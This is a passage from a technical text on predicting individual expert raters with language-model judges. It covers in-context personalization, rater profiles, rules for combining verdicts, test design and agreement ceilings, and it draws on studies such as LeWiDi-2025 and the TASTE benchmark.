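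The intuition about coverage still holds for new raters. Three experts' weights can cover at most three directions, even if solutions differ in ten ways that matter to people in the field. A network trained on these three experts may predict their ratings well, but a fourth may care about something the network could not have learned from those ratings. A team that expects its panel to change should recruit raters with varied backgrounds, even if each supplies fewer ratings.

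## Giving a language-model judge an expert's past ratings

A network with a part for each rater needs more training whenever an expert joins the panel. A language-model judge can instead use the expert's past ratings as examples in its prompt. The prompt contains the rubric, then several solutions with the expert's scores, then the new solution and a request for the score this expert would give. This is called in-context learning, and it lets the model adapt to the examples without any change to its weights.

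Suppose a prompt contains proofs P, Q and R with Chen's scores of 80, 60 and 40, and the lower-scoring proofs spell out more steps. The model may then predict a high score for a terse new proof. Many other explanations fit the three ratings equally well, as was true for the per-rater lines. But a language model's training data includes much writing about what mathematicians value, so its predictions are more likely to reflect a preference for brevity than a dislike of long bibliographies.

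To find out what the expert's own ratings contribute, a team needs to compare the judge that is given them with two others. One is given only the rubric. The other is given the same number of examples from other experts, because any examples will teach a model something about how people use the scale.

### A test on business ideas

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, made both comparisons. Their experts gave 3,109 scores to 307 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents in language processing, computer science and materials chemistry. The scores covered six dimensions: specificity, technical validity, innovativeness, competitive advantage, need validity (whether users need the product) and market size.

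The experts first scored how specific each idea was, from 1 to 4, and only ideas that scored 3 or 4 went further. On the technical side, they then scored technical validity and, unless the patented technology seemed unsuitable, innovativeness and competitive advantage. On the business side, they scored need validity and market size. Scoring in stages spares experts from estimating the market for a product they can't understand, but it also removes many weak ideas, which tends to lower alpha.

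Agreement on exact scores was poor. In language processing and materials chemistry, nine of the twelve alphas were below 0.1. The exceptions were innovativeness in both fields (0.33 and 0.46) and market size in language processing (0.48). Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts agreed more about which ideas were above average. They measured this with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of ideas that both experts rated above their own median, divided by the number that at least one expert rated above their own median.

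The two measures have different chance levels, though. Alpha is 0 by chance, while two experts who each pick half of the ideas at random have an expected Jaccard similarity of about 0.33. One of the study's figures for computer science is 0.33. A Jaccard similarity that is higher than alpha is therefore weak evidence of more agreement.

The researchers tested the judges mainly with four versions of the language model Qwen3. The personalized judge was given up to nine of the target expert's ratings, and the aggregate judge was given the same number from other experts. All examples came from the same field and dimension as the new idea but from different patents. With the rubric alone, the judges' agreement with the experts was near zero on many dimensions. Adding other experts' ratings usually improved agreement, and using the target expert's own ratings instead improved it further on most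 dimensions.

The table shows two measures of whether a judge with nine examples picked the same ideas as the expert. The first is the Jaccard similarity of their above-median ideas. The second is the share of the expert's top half that was also in the judge's top half.

| Dimension | Above median, aggregate | Above median, personalized | Top half, aggregate | Top half, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
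| Specificity | 0.747 | 0.780 | 0.594 | 0.638 |
| Technical validity | 0.594 | 0.714 | 0.455 | 0.621 |
| Innovativeness | 0.759 | 0.715 | 0.681 | 0.560 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.660 | 0.638 |
| Need validity | 0.483 | 0.574 | 0.611 | 0.619 |
| Market size | 0.567 | 0.648 | 0.486 | 0.667 |

The second measure is easier to interpret, because random choice would give 0.5. On technical validity and market size, the aggregate judge did slightly worse than chance, while the personalized judge found about two thirds of the expert's favourites. Averaged over all six dimensions, the gain was small, from 0.58 to 0.62.

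The above-median figures look higher mainly because of ties. If two sets each held half of the ideas and had 45.5% of their members in common, their Jaccard similarity would be 0.29, but the aggregate judge scored 0.594 on technical validity. The above-median sets must have held much more than half of the ideas, probably because many ideas tied at the median. If each set held three quarters of the ideas, picking both sets at random would give a similarity of 0.6.

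The aggregate judge did better on innovativeness by both measures, and on competitive advantage by the second. Its lead on innovativeness may come from shared standards, which make other people's ratings a better guide, since the experts agreed most consistently on that dimension. Shared standards don't explain its lead on competitive advantage, where the experts hardly agreed. Both leads could also be chance, as the results have no confidence intervals.

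With GPT-5 mini, the personalized judge had a higher alpha than the aggregate judge on need validity (0.404 versus 0.189) and market size (0.257 versus 0.048). The two judges were level on innovativeness. Even the personalized judge had a negative alpha on technical validity and competitive advantage, so nine examples were not enough to reproduce an expert's scores.

### Strictness, standards and invented reasons

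In one of Hirota and colleagues' cases, the idea was to apply a patent for customising user interfaces to electronic medical records, so that the screen would depend on the user's role. The expert gave this a 2 for innovativeness on a scale from 1 to 5. The personalized judge also gave it a 2, calling it a known use that few had explored. The aggregate judge gave it a 4, calling it "a plausible but not obvious extension of the patent". The two judges described the idea similarly but had different thresholds for calling something innovative.

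The personalized judge may therefore have learned only that this expert is strict. Learning an expert's usual level is enough to raise alpha, even if the judge ignores what the ideas contain. The top-half measure is a better test because it compares rankings, so the gains on technical validity and market size suggest that the judge learned more than strictness on those two criteria. Shuffling the expert's scores among the example ideas would be a further check. The examples would still show how strict the expert was, but the scores would no longer be tied to the ideas' content.

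Hirota and colleagues also compared the reasons the judges wrote. When two experts agreed more, their personalized judges gave more similar reasons (a correlation of 0.31). The other two judges showed no such relationship. The researchers conclude that the personalized judges capture how experts reason. However, the examples contained scores without explanations, so each judge had to invent reasons for its score, and two judges that give an idea the same score will tend to justify it in similar ways.

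The study did not test a judge given both the target expert's own ratings and the panel's, though most teams have to decide whether to combine the two. Its aggregate judge was given only other people's ratings. Partial pooling suggests that a mixture would often do best when the expert has supplied few ratings. The study also compared every judge only with individual experts, not with the panel's average, which an aggregate judge might predict better.

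### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

LeWiDi, short for Learning with Disagreements, is a series of competitions for systems that model disagreement between raters. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe the third edition, in which 15 teams took part. One task was to predict how each rater had labelled an item, and the other was to predict the distribution of labels across an item's raters. There were four datasets:

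- Sarcasm: 872 people rated how sarcastic a reply was, from 1 to 6.
- Irony: 506 people said whether a social media reply was ironic, in nine languages.
- Paraphrase: four people rated how closely two questions matched, from −5 to 5, and explained each score.
- Entailment: the four people in Chew and colleagues' dataset judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label.

Opt-ICL won both tasks, DeMeVa came second, and twinhter came third. All three first predicted individual raters' ratings, then derived the group's distribution from those predictions. Averaging predicted ratings worked badly for Ren and colleagues, but they averaged all 23 heads, while Opt-ICL averaged only the predictions for the people who had rated the item.

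*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning system, which uses Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. The model is trained in two steps. The first step trains it on more than 40 other datasets to adapt to examples in its prompt. The second trains it on the competition data, with prompts that each contain one rater's ratings. To predict a rating, the system fills a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens (word fragments) with randomly chosen ratings by the target rater. The prompt fits about 16 examples from the irony data and 29 to 35 from the others.

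The system then reads off the probability of each possible label. For scores on a scale, it predicts the median of this distribution, which minimises the expected distance from the true score. Suppose the model gives an expert a 40% chance of scoring a solution 1, and a 30% chance each of scoring it 3 or 4. Predicting the most likely score, 1, would be off by 1.5 points on average, while predicting the median, 3, would be off by 1.1.

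The table shows the error in predicting individual raters. For irony and entailment, the error is the share of labels the system got wrong. For the other two, it is the average distance from the true score, as a fraction of the scale's range.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
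| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Opt-ICL with one example | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Opt-ICL's model without training | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |

On the irony data, only Opt-ICL clearly beat the baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters made it hard to predict each rater's labels. But the sarcasm data had even more raters, with fewer ratings each, and several teams beat the baseline there. The irony task may have been harder because it covered nine languages, and because its yes-or-no labels carry less information about a rater than the sarcasm task's scores from 1 to 6.

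When Sorensen and Choi cut the number of examples in the prompt to one, performance dropped on every dataset. On the paraphrase data, the error rose from 0.119 to 0.216, even though the prompt still named the rater and the model had trained on that rater's labels. The examples in the prompt were therefore much more useful than what the model had learned about each rater in training.

However, with examples but without the two training steps, the same model did worse than the baseline on irony. Training made little difference on the paraphrase and entailment data, which had only 50 test items each. On sarcasm and irony, an untrained version with 27 billion parameters beat the smaller untrained model but not the smaller trained one.

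Chen and colleagues found a similar gap on the entailment data with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. It predicted 47% of a rater's labels correctly without examples, 54% with 50 examples and 64% after training on several hundred of the rater's annotations. They then trained it to prefer the target rater's explanations to those of other raters who had chosen the same label. The outputs became easier to recognise as that rater's, but label accuracy fell to 63%. Much larger models narrowed the gap between prompting and training, so a team with access to a strong model should try prompting first.

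### Choosing which ratings to include

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, compared two ways to choose ten examples per rater. One picks items that resemble the new one without duplicating each other. It adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the candidate with the highest value of

0.7 × similarity to the new item − 0.3 × highest similarity to an example already chosen

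Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to the new proof and 0.95 to an example already in the prompt. Its value is 0.345. A second candidate, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.2, has a value of 0.43, so it goes into the prompt instead.

The other method chooses examples whose mix of labels matches the expert's. If an expert accepts 60% of proofs, about six of the ten examples are acceptances. This shows the model how strict the expert is, but the examples may have little in common with the new proof.

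With GPT-4o, choosing examples by similarity or by matched labels made little difference to predictions of individual raters. The error was 0.175 with similar examples and 0.172 with matched labels on sarcasm, and 0.294 and 0.300 on irony. Matching labels helped more with the predicted distribution on sarcasm, where it reduced the error from 0.84 to 0.79. Similarity may have helped so little because the method finds texts on the same topic, and a rater's standard may depend on something else. For example, two proofs can both be about prime numbers but differ in everything Chen cares about.

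A third approach is to choose examples with varied scores. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) does this to build a judge of short stories. It groups a fifth of the 97 rated stories by their pattern of scores, picks representative examples from the groups and checks the judge against human ratings of the rest. This judge predicts average ratings, but the method would also work for one expert's history. It would ensure that the prompt includes, say, a proof that Chen found original but badly written.

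All these studies used short texts. A prompt of 3,000 tokens holds 35 pairs of questions but perhaps only one long proof, so a team that rates long solutions must use much longer prompts or summarise the examples. Computing time matters too, as Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours on one GPU to predict 18,693 irony labels, or about 4.5 seconds per label. A team can save much of this time by using the same examples for every solution and putting them at the start of the prompt, because the model can then process them once and reuse the result.

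### Adding the expert's explanations

When an expert explains a score, the model may not have to guess the reason for it. For example, if Chen's 40 for proof R comes with the note "far too long", the model can infer that Chen probably objected to the proof's length and not its bibliography.

In Ignatev and colleagues' tests, explanations usually helped on the paraphrase data but had mixed effects on entailment. With GPT-4o and matched labels, adding explanations to the examples reduced the error for individual raters from 0.14 to 0.13 on paraphrase and from 0.25 to 0.23 on entailment. The error in the predicted distribution fell further, from 1.25 to 1.12 on paraphrase and from 0.44 to 0.38 on entailment. With Llama 3.1, however, explanations made the entailment predictions worse, raising the error for individual raters from 0.22 to 0.25. These differences are small for a test of 50 items.

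The models picked up some personal habits. One paraphrase rater gave a 0 to most pairs of questions that didn't contradict each other, including unrelated pairs, which other raters scored below 0. The models copied this habit, and they never predicted a 0 for two raters who rarely gave one. But they often predicted that everyone would agree about items that looked straightforward. In one such item, a post recalls the days when a few old coins could last someone a day, and the reply asks, "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found the reply ironic. Like the rater-specific networks that Homayounirad and colleagues tested, the models imitated raters' general habits well but did not show where raters would disagree.

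*twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025) adds the rater's own explanation of an item to the text that its model has to label. An explanation such as "the companies are different" nearly states the verdict, so including it can make a system look better than it is. A new solution has no such explanation until the expert has judged it, so twinhter's first places on paraphrase and entailment are weak evidence of how well it would predict an expert's future ratings. The judge should therefore get explanations only with past examples.

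### Describing an expert in words

A team can give the judge a language model's summary of an expert's ratings instead of the ratings themselves. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues tested such summaries in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), using six datasets of opinions, moral judgments and ratings of AI outputs. One model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of the values that would explain them. A second model predicts the person's other ratings from the profile. The researchers trained this second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

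They measured the information in a profile by how much it reduced the second model's prediction loss, compared with giving that model no information about the person. On the four large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information in the ratings. Another advantage of profiles is that Chen could read one, such as "prefers short proofs and tolerates gaps that an expert can fill", and correct it if it is wrong.

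Profiles did much worse in Chen and colleagues' study. With Qwen3-4B, a profile alone raised label accuracy on entailment only from 47% to 49%, and it did not help on paraphrase. Training may explain the difference, since Sorensen and colleagues had trained their second model to use profiles. The tasks also differed, and a short profile can describe someone's political outlook more easily than the fine distinctions a rater makes between sentences. Adding the profile to the 50 examples gave slightly better label predictions than the examples alone, so a team can use both if it has the resources.

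### Why background information sometimes helps

Removing raters' demographic details from Opt-ICL's prompts made no significant difference on three datasets and slightly raised the error on irony, from 0.289 to 0.295. Yet McMaster, a team that trained a smaller language model on the same data, reported gains from demographic details, especially nationality and ethnicity. The simplest explanation is that Opt-ICL's prompts already included the rater's past ratings. Once a prompt includes 30 of Ana's verdicts, her age and nationality add little. McMaster's model was given no such examples, so even weak information about the rater could help.

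All the raters in the LeWiDi test data had appeared in the training data, so the details may also have helped trained systems to recognise particular people, as with Zhang and Çöltekin's hate speech data. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), training language models on demographic attributes did not significantly improve their predictions, but training them on individuals' own annotations did, by a relatively large margin.

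*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) uses two datasets of hateful and offensive comments. For the larger one, the test set contained only people who were not in the training data. Cai and Zafarani measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random offensive comment above a random harmless one. When they added demographic details to the prompts of three small language models without training the models, AUC fell in five of six comparisons, by up to eight points. Training a model to use the details worked better. Their method first predicts from the text alone, then adds a demographic correction that grows with the uncertainty of the first prediction. With one base model, it raised AUC by 0.3 points on the larger dataset and 4.2 on the smaller one.

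Over 1,400 random splits of the larger dataset, which had 11,143 raters, demographic details tended to help more when there was more training data and when the test raters' combinations of attributes had also appeared in training. A panel of a dozen experts is too small to teach a model how pure and applied mathematicians differ, so adding "applied mathematician" to a prompt relies on whatever the model already associates with the phrase.

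### Starting with a new expert

The judge needs a different prompt for an expert who has no past ratings. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that their competition didn't test this case. The safest default is to prompt with the rubric and examples from the whole panel, which amounts to a global model. Demographic details are a poor substitute for ratings. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, these details gave little information except on a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

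A few ratings from a new rater allow a better guess. Sorensen and colleagues chose a small number of profiles that together described the training raters well, then gave each new rater the profile that best predicted their first ratings. Eight shared profiles predicted about as well as a separate profile for each person on the political survey and a dataset of toxicity ratings, but captured much less of the benefit of separate profiles on hate speech and moral judgments.

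Suppose a panel has two profiles, one that values completeness and one that values brevity, and a new expert, Dana, judges three proofs. The completeness profile gives Dana's three verdicts probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the brevity profile gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Multiplying each profile's probabilities gives 0.168 for completeness and 0.120 for brevity, so completeness fits better, but only by a factor of 1.4. It would be safer to use both profiles, with weights of 58% and 42% if they were equally likely before Dana's verdicts. If completeness gives the next proof a 90% chance of Dana's approval and brevity gives it 30%, the combined prediction is 65%.

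The team can learn more from the same number of ratings by choosing proofs for which the two profiles lead to different verdicts. Either rating from Dana is then informative, whereas a proof acceptable under both profiles reveals almost nothing about Dana. Dana could also write a first profile, which the team can check against these ratings. As more ratings arrive, Dana's examples can gradually replace the panel's in the prompt.

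## Testing which model suits the decision

People who use predicted ratings usually have to make one decision about each solution, even when the experts apply different standards. A journal, for example, either accepts or rejects a proof. The rule for combining several predicted verdicts into one can change the outcome as much as the choice of model, so a team should choose the rule first and then test which model works best with it.

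### Reaching one verdict

Suppose a system predicts that three experts would accept a proof with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and that they decide independently. The proof's chance of passing depends on the rule:

| The proof passes if | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, picked at random, accepts it | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.63 |
| A majority accept it | 0.144 (all three) + 0.628 (exactly two) | 0.77 |
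| All three accept it | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.14 |
| At least one accepts it | 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.98 |

The mean, 0.63, suits a journal that sends each submission to a single referee. If the three experts represent a wider readership, it also estimates the share of those readers who would approve. A majority vote suits a panel whose members have equal standing and must return one verdict. It doesn't reflect how strongly a dissenter objects, so nobody gains by exaggerating, but a serious objection can go unnoticed. If the question is whether the proof contains an error, the team should weight the verdicts by the experts' accuracy, as Dawid–Skene does, or check the objection.

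Requiring all three experts to accept makes sense when a wrong acceptance does far more harm than a wrong rejection, or when each expert checks something different, such as a drug trial's statistics, ethics and chemistry. The rule gets stricter as the panel grows. If each expert independently accepts a sound proof 90% of the time, all three experts on a panel accept it 73% of the time, and all ten on a larger panel only 35%. Passing anything that at least one expert accepts works for an early shortlist, because a later review can remove the bad ideas.

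How sure the team has to be also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the panel decides by majority, and publishing a proof that the majority would reject does four times as much harm as turning away one that it would accept. If p is the probability that the majority would accept the proof, publishing is the better choice only when p > 4 × (1 − p), so p has to exceed 0.8. At 0.77, the journal should decline the proof or ask the experts themselves.

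Teams should combine the probabilities before rounding them. If each of three experts has a 55% chance of accepting, rounding first predicts that all three will accept, but the chance of that is 17% if their verdicts are independent. Dependence between verdicts can change the result considerably. If the individual chances are 90%, 80% and 20%, the chance that a majority accepts could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, and the chance that all three accept anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how the verdicts depend on one another. A team can test the independence assumption by comparing how often real panels accepted unanimously with how often the system predicted they would.

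### Choosing whose judgments count

Any voting rule needs a list of voters. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has developers choose that list openly. Its system learns from a dataset whose raters belong to different groups, and the developer decides how many jury seats go to raters with particular characteristics. For each new item, the system draws raters from the dataset to fill the seats, predicts each juror's verdict and averages the predictions. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages, so one unusual draw has little effect.

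How a jury's seats are divided between groups can decide the outcome. Suppose applied mathematicians accept a computer-assisted proof with probability 0.8 and pure mathematicians accept it with probability 0.4. A jury with six of each gives an average of 0.6, while one with nine pure and three applied mathematicians gives 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.55, only the evenly split jury accepts the proof. A global model also weights the groups, but nobody has to state the weights, and the group that supplied the most ratings has the most influence.

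If a group supplied few ratings, the predictions for its simulated jurors are weak. Changing how jury seats are allocated also cannot add a viewpoint that is missing from the dataset.

### Fitting the models and holding out data

Once the team has a rule, it can fit the global, per-rater and partially pooled models. All three need the same training ratings, solution descriptions and tuning effort. A simple baseline that always predicts each rater's own average is also worth including. If a per-rater model can't beat this baseline, it has learned only how strict each rater is.

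The test data should resemble the system's future work:

| The system will predict | Hold out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known experts' ratings of new solutions | Whole solutions, with everyone's ratings of them | Near copies of a test solution remain in the training data |
| Ratings by experts who join later | Whole raters, apart from a few ratings for fitting their individual terms | The test uses more starting ratings than a new expert will supply |
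| Next year's ratings | The latest ratings | The experts' criteria change over time |

Related solutions have to stay together when the data is split into training and test sets. Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on invented raters, each of whom compared many pairs of responses to the same prompts. The researchers held out whole prompts. Holding out random pairs would have exaggerated the benefit of training, because a trained model could have memorised which responses won, unlike the untrained baseline.

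The choice of test raters can matter as much. Raj's shared reward model predicted 64.0% of choices by people absent from its training data, and 68.3% in the test of individual calibration, where most of the people had been in the training data. The two tests may differ in other ways, but a team that expects new experts should plan around the lower figure.

Random variation in training can also determine which model scores best. In Eldagla and colleagues' tuning runs, changing only the random starting point moved accuracy by about three percentage points, while neighbouring settings differed by about a tenth of a point. They therefore started every run from the same point. Otherwise, a team can easily choose a run that scored well by chance. The team should also choose settings on separate validation data, so that the test data remain a fair check.

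### Removing and swapping the individual terms

If the partially pooled model performs best, the team can test in two ways whether its individual terms are the reason. It can set every rater's terms to the group's average and see whether the predictions get worse. It can also predict each rater's scores with another rater's terms. The swapped model has the same number of parameters and the same training, so if it does worse, the individual terms must contain information about particular people.

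The opening example shows what a swap can reveal. Here is how well different lines predict Ana's scores of 40, 50 and 60 for proofs P, Q and R:

| Line used | Root-mean-square error | Pairs of proofs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Ben's | 30 | 3 of 3 |
| Chen's | 26.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Global model's | 15.6 | None, because it predicts three ties |

Substituting Chen for Ana gives a smaller error than substituting Ben, even though Chen ranks the proofs in the opposite order from Ana. The results of a swap should therefore include the ordering as well as the error. If swapping increases the error but doesn't worsen the ordering, the individual terms capture strictness. If it also worsens the ordering, they capture differences in what people value.

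If a network has a part for each rater, removing those parts after training can make them look more useful than they are, because the shared layers may never have learned to work without them. The team should also train a global model from the start and compare the full network with it.

Different weights for different raters do not prove that the raters have different standards. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people into two random halves and fitted a shared preference direction to each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet the direction from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices correctly, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. Very different weights can produce nearly the same predictions, so a team should compare the models' predictions.

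### Choosing a measure

No single measure suits every use:

| Use | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking solutions for one expert | Share of pairs in the right order | Strictness |
| Forecasting an expert's score | Typical error in points | A wrong order, when the scores are close |
| Predicting an expert's verdict | Share of correct verdicts, for acceptances and rejections separately | Whether the probabilities are accurate |
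| Predicting the panel's decision | Share of correct decisions, weighted by the cost of mistakes | Individual errors that cancel out |

A model that predicts individual experts well can still predict the group's decision poorly. Ren and colleagues' separate heads were best at predicting individual labels but did poorly on the aggregate label. Even when predictions are combined soundly, errors are more likely to change the group verdict where experts disagree. Suppose a system predicts each of three experts' verdicts correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of its predictions will match the experts' majority on about 90% of the proofs where they are unanimous, but on only about 70% of those where they split two to one. Contested proofs are often the ones for which a team wants help, so the team should report accuracy on them separately.

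The voting rules also need accurate probabilities. When the model predicts a 0.9 probability that an expert will accept a proof, the expert should accept about nine in ten such proofs. If three experts each accept only eight in ten, the chance that all three accept a proof is 51%, not the predicted 73%, assuming independent votes.

Finally, the team has to decide whether to weight each rating or each rater equally. If one expert supplied half of the test ratings, an average over ratings gives that expert half of the weight.

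### Why two PRISM results do not conflict

On PRISM, Raj found that calibrating each rater reduced the error in predicted scores by 8.6%. On the same dataset, Eldagla and colleagues found that a preference direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else. Both can be true because Raj's calibration changes the score predicted for each response but, if the slope is positive, not which response ranks higher. To predict choices better, a model would need a different underlying score for each person, which is what Eldagla and colleagues tried to find.

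The simplest reading is that PRISM's raters clearly differ in how they use the scale, but any differences in what they prefer are too weak or too irregular for this method to detect. The test, which used 15,754 held-out pairs, had limited precision. If two equally accurate models disagreed on a tenth of those pairs, chance could produce an accuracy gap of up to half a percentage point, or somewhat more because the pairs are clustered by person.

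A team with similar data can use one shared model to rank responses and still calibrate each person's scores. Calibration also matters for predicting individual verdicts. With a pass mark of 65, Ana rejects all three proofs and Ben accepts them all, so a model could predict their preferences perfectly and still get all of Ana's verdicts wrong.

Pair accuracy also doesn't measure how well the rewards work for training an AI system. In Raj's reinforcement-learning test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once training had moved the model far from its starting point, while the corrected reward held up. On held-out pairs, calibration improved the average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, by 5.7%. The median change was near zero, so a minority of people accounted for most of the gain.

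### Comparing a judge with an agreement ceiling

A judge's correlation with human ratings is hard to interpret without a comparison. One useful comparison is the correlation a perfect judge would reach, which is the square root of the reliability of the panel's average. Another is how well one panel member's ratings correlate with the average of the rest. Panel members make mistakes, so a good judge can exceed the second figure without being perfect.

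Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reports both figures for SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries by 16 AI systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary on four qualities. The table covers two of them and uses a judge based on the 32-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5:

| Correlation with the panel's average | Experts, coherence | Experts, relevance | Crowd, coherence | Crowd, relevance |
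|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| One member against the rest | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Ceiling | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The judge seems to match an individual expert on relevance. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because it is compared with the average of three experts, while each expert is compared with the noisier average of the other two. The judge would score about 0.56 against an average of two. The experts had also seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the two rounds, so the human figures partly reflect that influence.

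The crowdworkers' ratings are just as reliable as the experts', but the judge barely predicts them. Narayanan tested six sizes of the model. From the smallest to the largest, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, while agreement with the crowd stayed between 0.019 and 0.053. The experts' average rating predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. A team that tested the judge only against the crowd would have concluded that it was useless.

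Reliability measures agreement within a group, not whether the group is judging the quality the team cares about. In the crowd's ratings, the article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variance, while the system that wrote the summary explained about 1%, no more than chance would produce. In the experts' ratings, the system explained 18% to 34%. A team that wants to compare AI systems can run the same check on its own ratings before using them to validate a judge.

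Narayanan's study doesn't show why the groups differed. The crowdworkers rated once and didn't see other people's scores, so procedure as well as expertise may have contributed to the difference. The result also comes from a single dataset. It is still a good reason to report a judge's agreement with each group of raters separately, because merging the groups would have produced a middling figure that described neither.

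A judge can even exceed a published ceiling without being good enough. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) evaluated their own company's literature search tool. A Claude Sonnet 5 judge decided whether answers to medical questions stated the required facts, and three experts checked a sample. The judge's intraclass correlation with the experts' consensus was 0.86, while the experts' own figure was 0.74. But the company declined to call the judge adequate because the experts' alpha on whether an answer stated a fact was only 0.53, and the company had set 0.80 in advance as the minimum for approving a judge. When experts agree less with each other, a judge can more easily exceed their agreement, so doing so is weaker evidence that the judge is adequate.

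The ceiling can also vary within a dataset. In the same study, the experts' alpha was 0.75 on sepsis questions and 0.23 on neuroimmunology questions. A judge's overall score could therefore change just because the mix of topics changed.

### Judging AI safety research proposals

TASTE, a benchmark by Baig and colleagues, tests whether language models share researchers' preferences between proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts, and four of the ten researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart, and it treats that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

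The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of these preferences, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure by taking a score for each proposal from a researcher who had not discussed it with the person whose preference was the label. The two scores in a pair could come from different researchers, so differences in how strictly they scored probably lowered the estimate. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, human agreement was 83%.

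Researchers agreed on 53% of pairs before discussion and 49% after. Agreement rose to 68% only among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. The 77% therefore applies to clear cases, and researchers or a model are unlikely to do as well on a random pair of proposals.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is large, but its lead over other models is uncertain. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and the paper tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and rose similarly when it scored one proposal at a time, so its result is probably not all luck.

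A breakdown of the errors is more informative than the total. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies about 23% on the 18 pairs that answered the same prompt. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the prompt more directly, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on that. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' predicted probabilities by up to 25 points, and Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders to limit the effect.

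Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%, which guessing could plausibly explain, since a score on 92 pairs has to fall below about 40% before guessing becomes unlikely. A model that reliably scores lower than that has picked up something about the proposals but chooses the opposite of what the researchers prefer, much like Chen with Ana's proofs.

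A model that often disagrees with experts may still have good research judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead of opinions. Models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent carried them all out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing power than the best human expert to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between written proposals, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other. But when a team can observe how solutions turn out, outcomes are a better test than expert preferences, because a model gets credit for being right where the experts are wrong.

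### Allowing for raters who judge many solutions

Significance tests often treat every rating as a separate piece of evidence. If five experts each rate 100 solutions, the team has 500 ratings but only five people's standards. Suppose the experts compare the proofs of two AI systems on 100 problems and prefer the newer system by an average of 3 points. The correct variance of that average is

variance between experts / number of experts + remaining noise / number of ratings

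Suppose the experts' typical preferences for the newer system have a variance of 25, and the remaining noise has a variance of 400 per comparison.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 experts, 100 problems each, ignoring who rated what | 0.9 |
| 5 experts, 100 problems each, calculated correctly | 2.4 |
| 5 experts, 200 problems each | 2.3 |
| 10 experts, 50 problems each | 1.8 |

The wrong calculation makes a 3-point lead look decisive, while the correct one shows it could easily be chance. Doubling the number of problems barely reduces this uncertainty, but spreading the same 500 comparisons over ten experts reduces it much more. If the team only wants to know what these five experts think, the variance between experts no longer adds to the uncertainty, and adding problems is the better way to reduce it.

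Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled existing datasets to simulate a model that matches human raters and a slightly worse one, then tested how many ratings it took to tell them apart. One sampling method kept the same raters across all items, and another picked raters separately for each item, as if no one had rated more than one.

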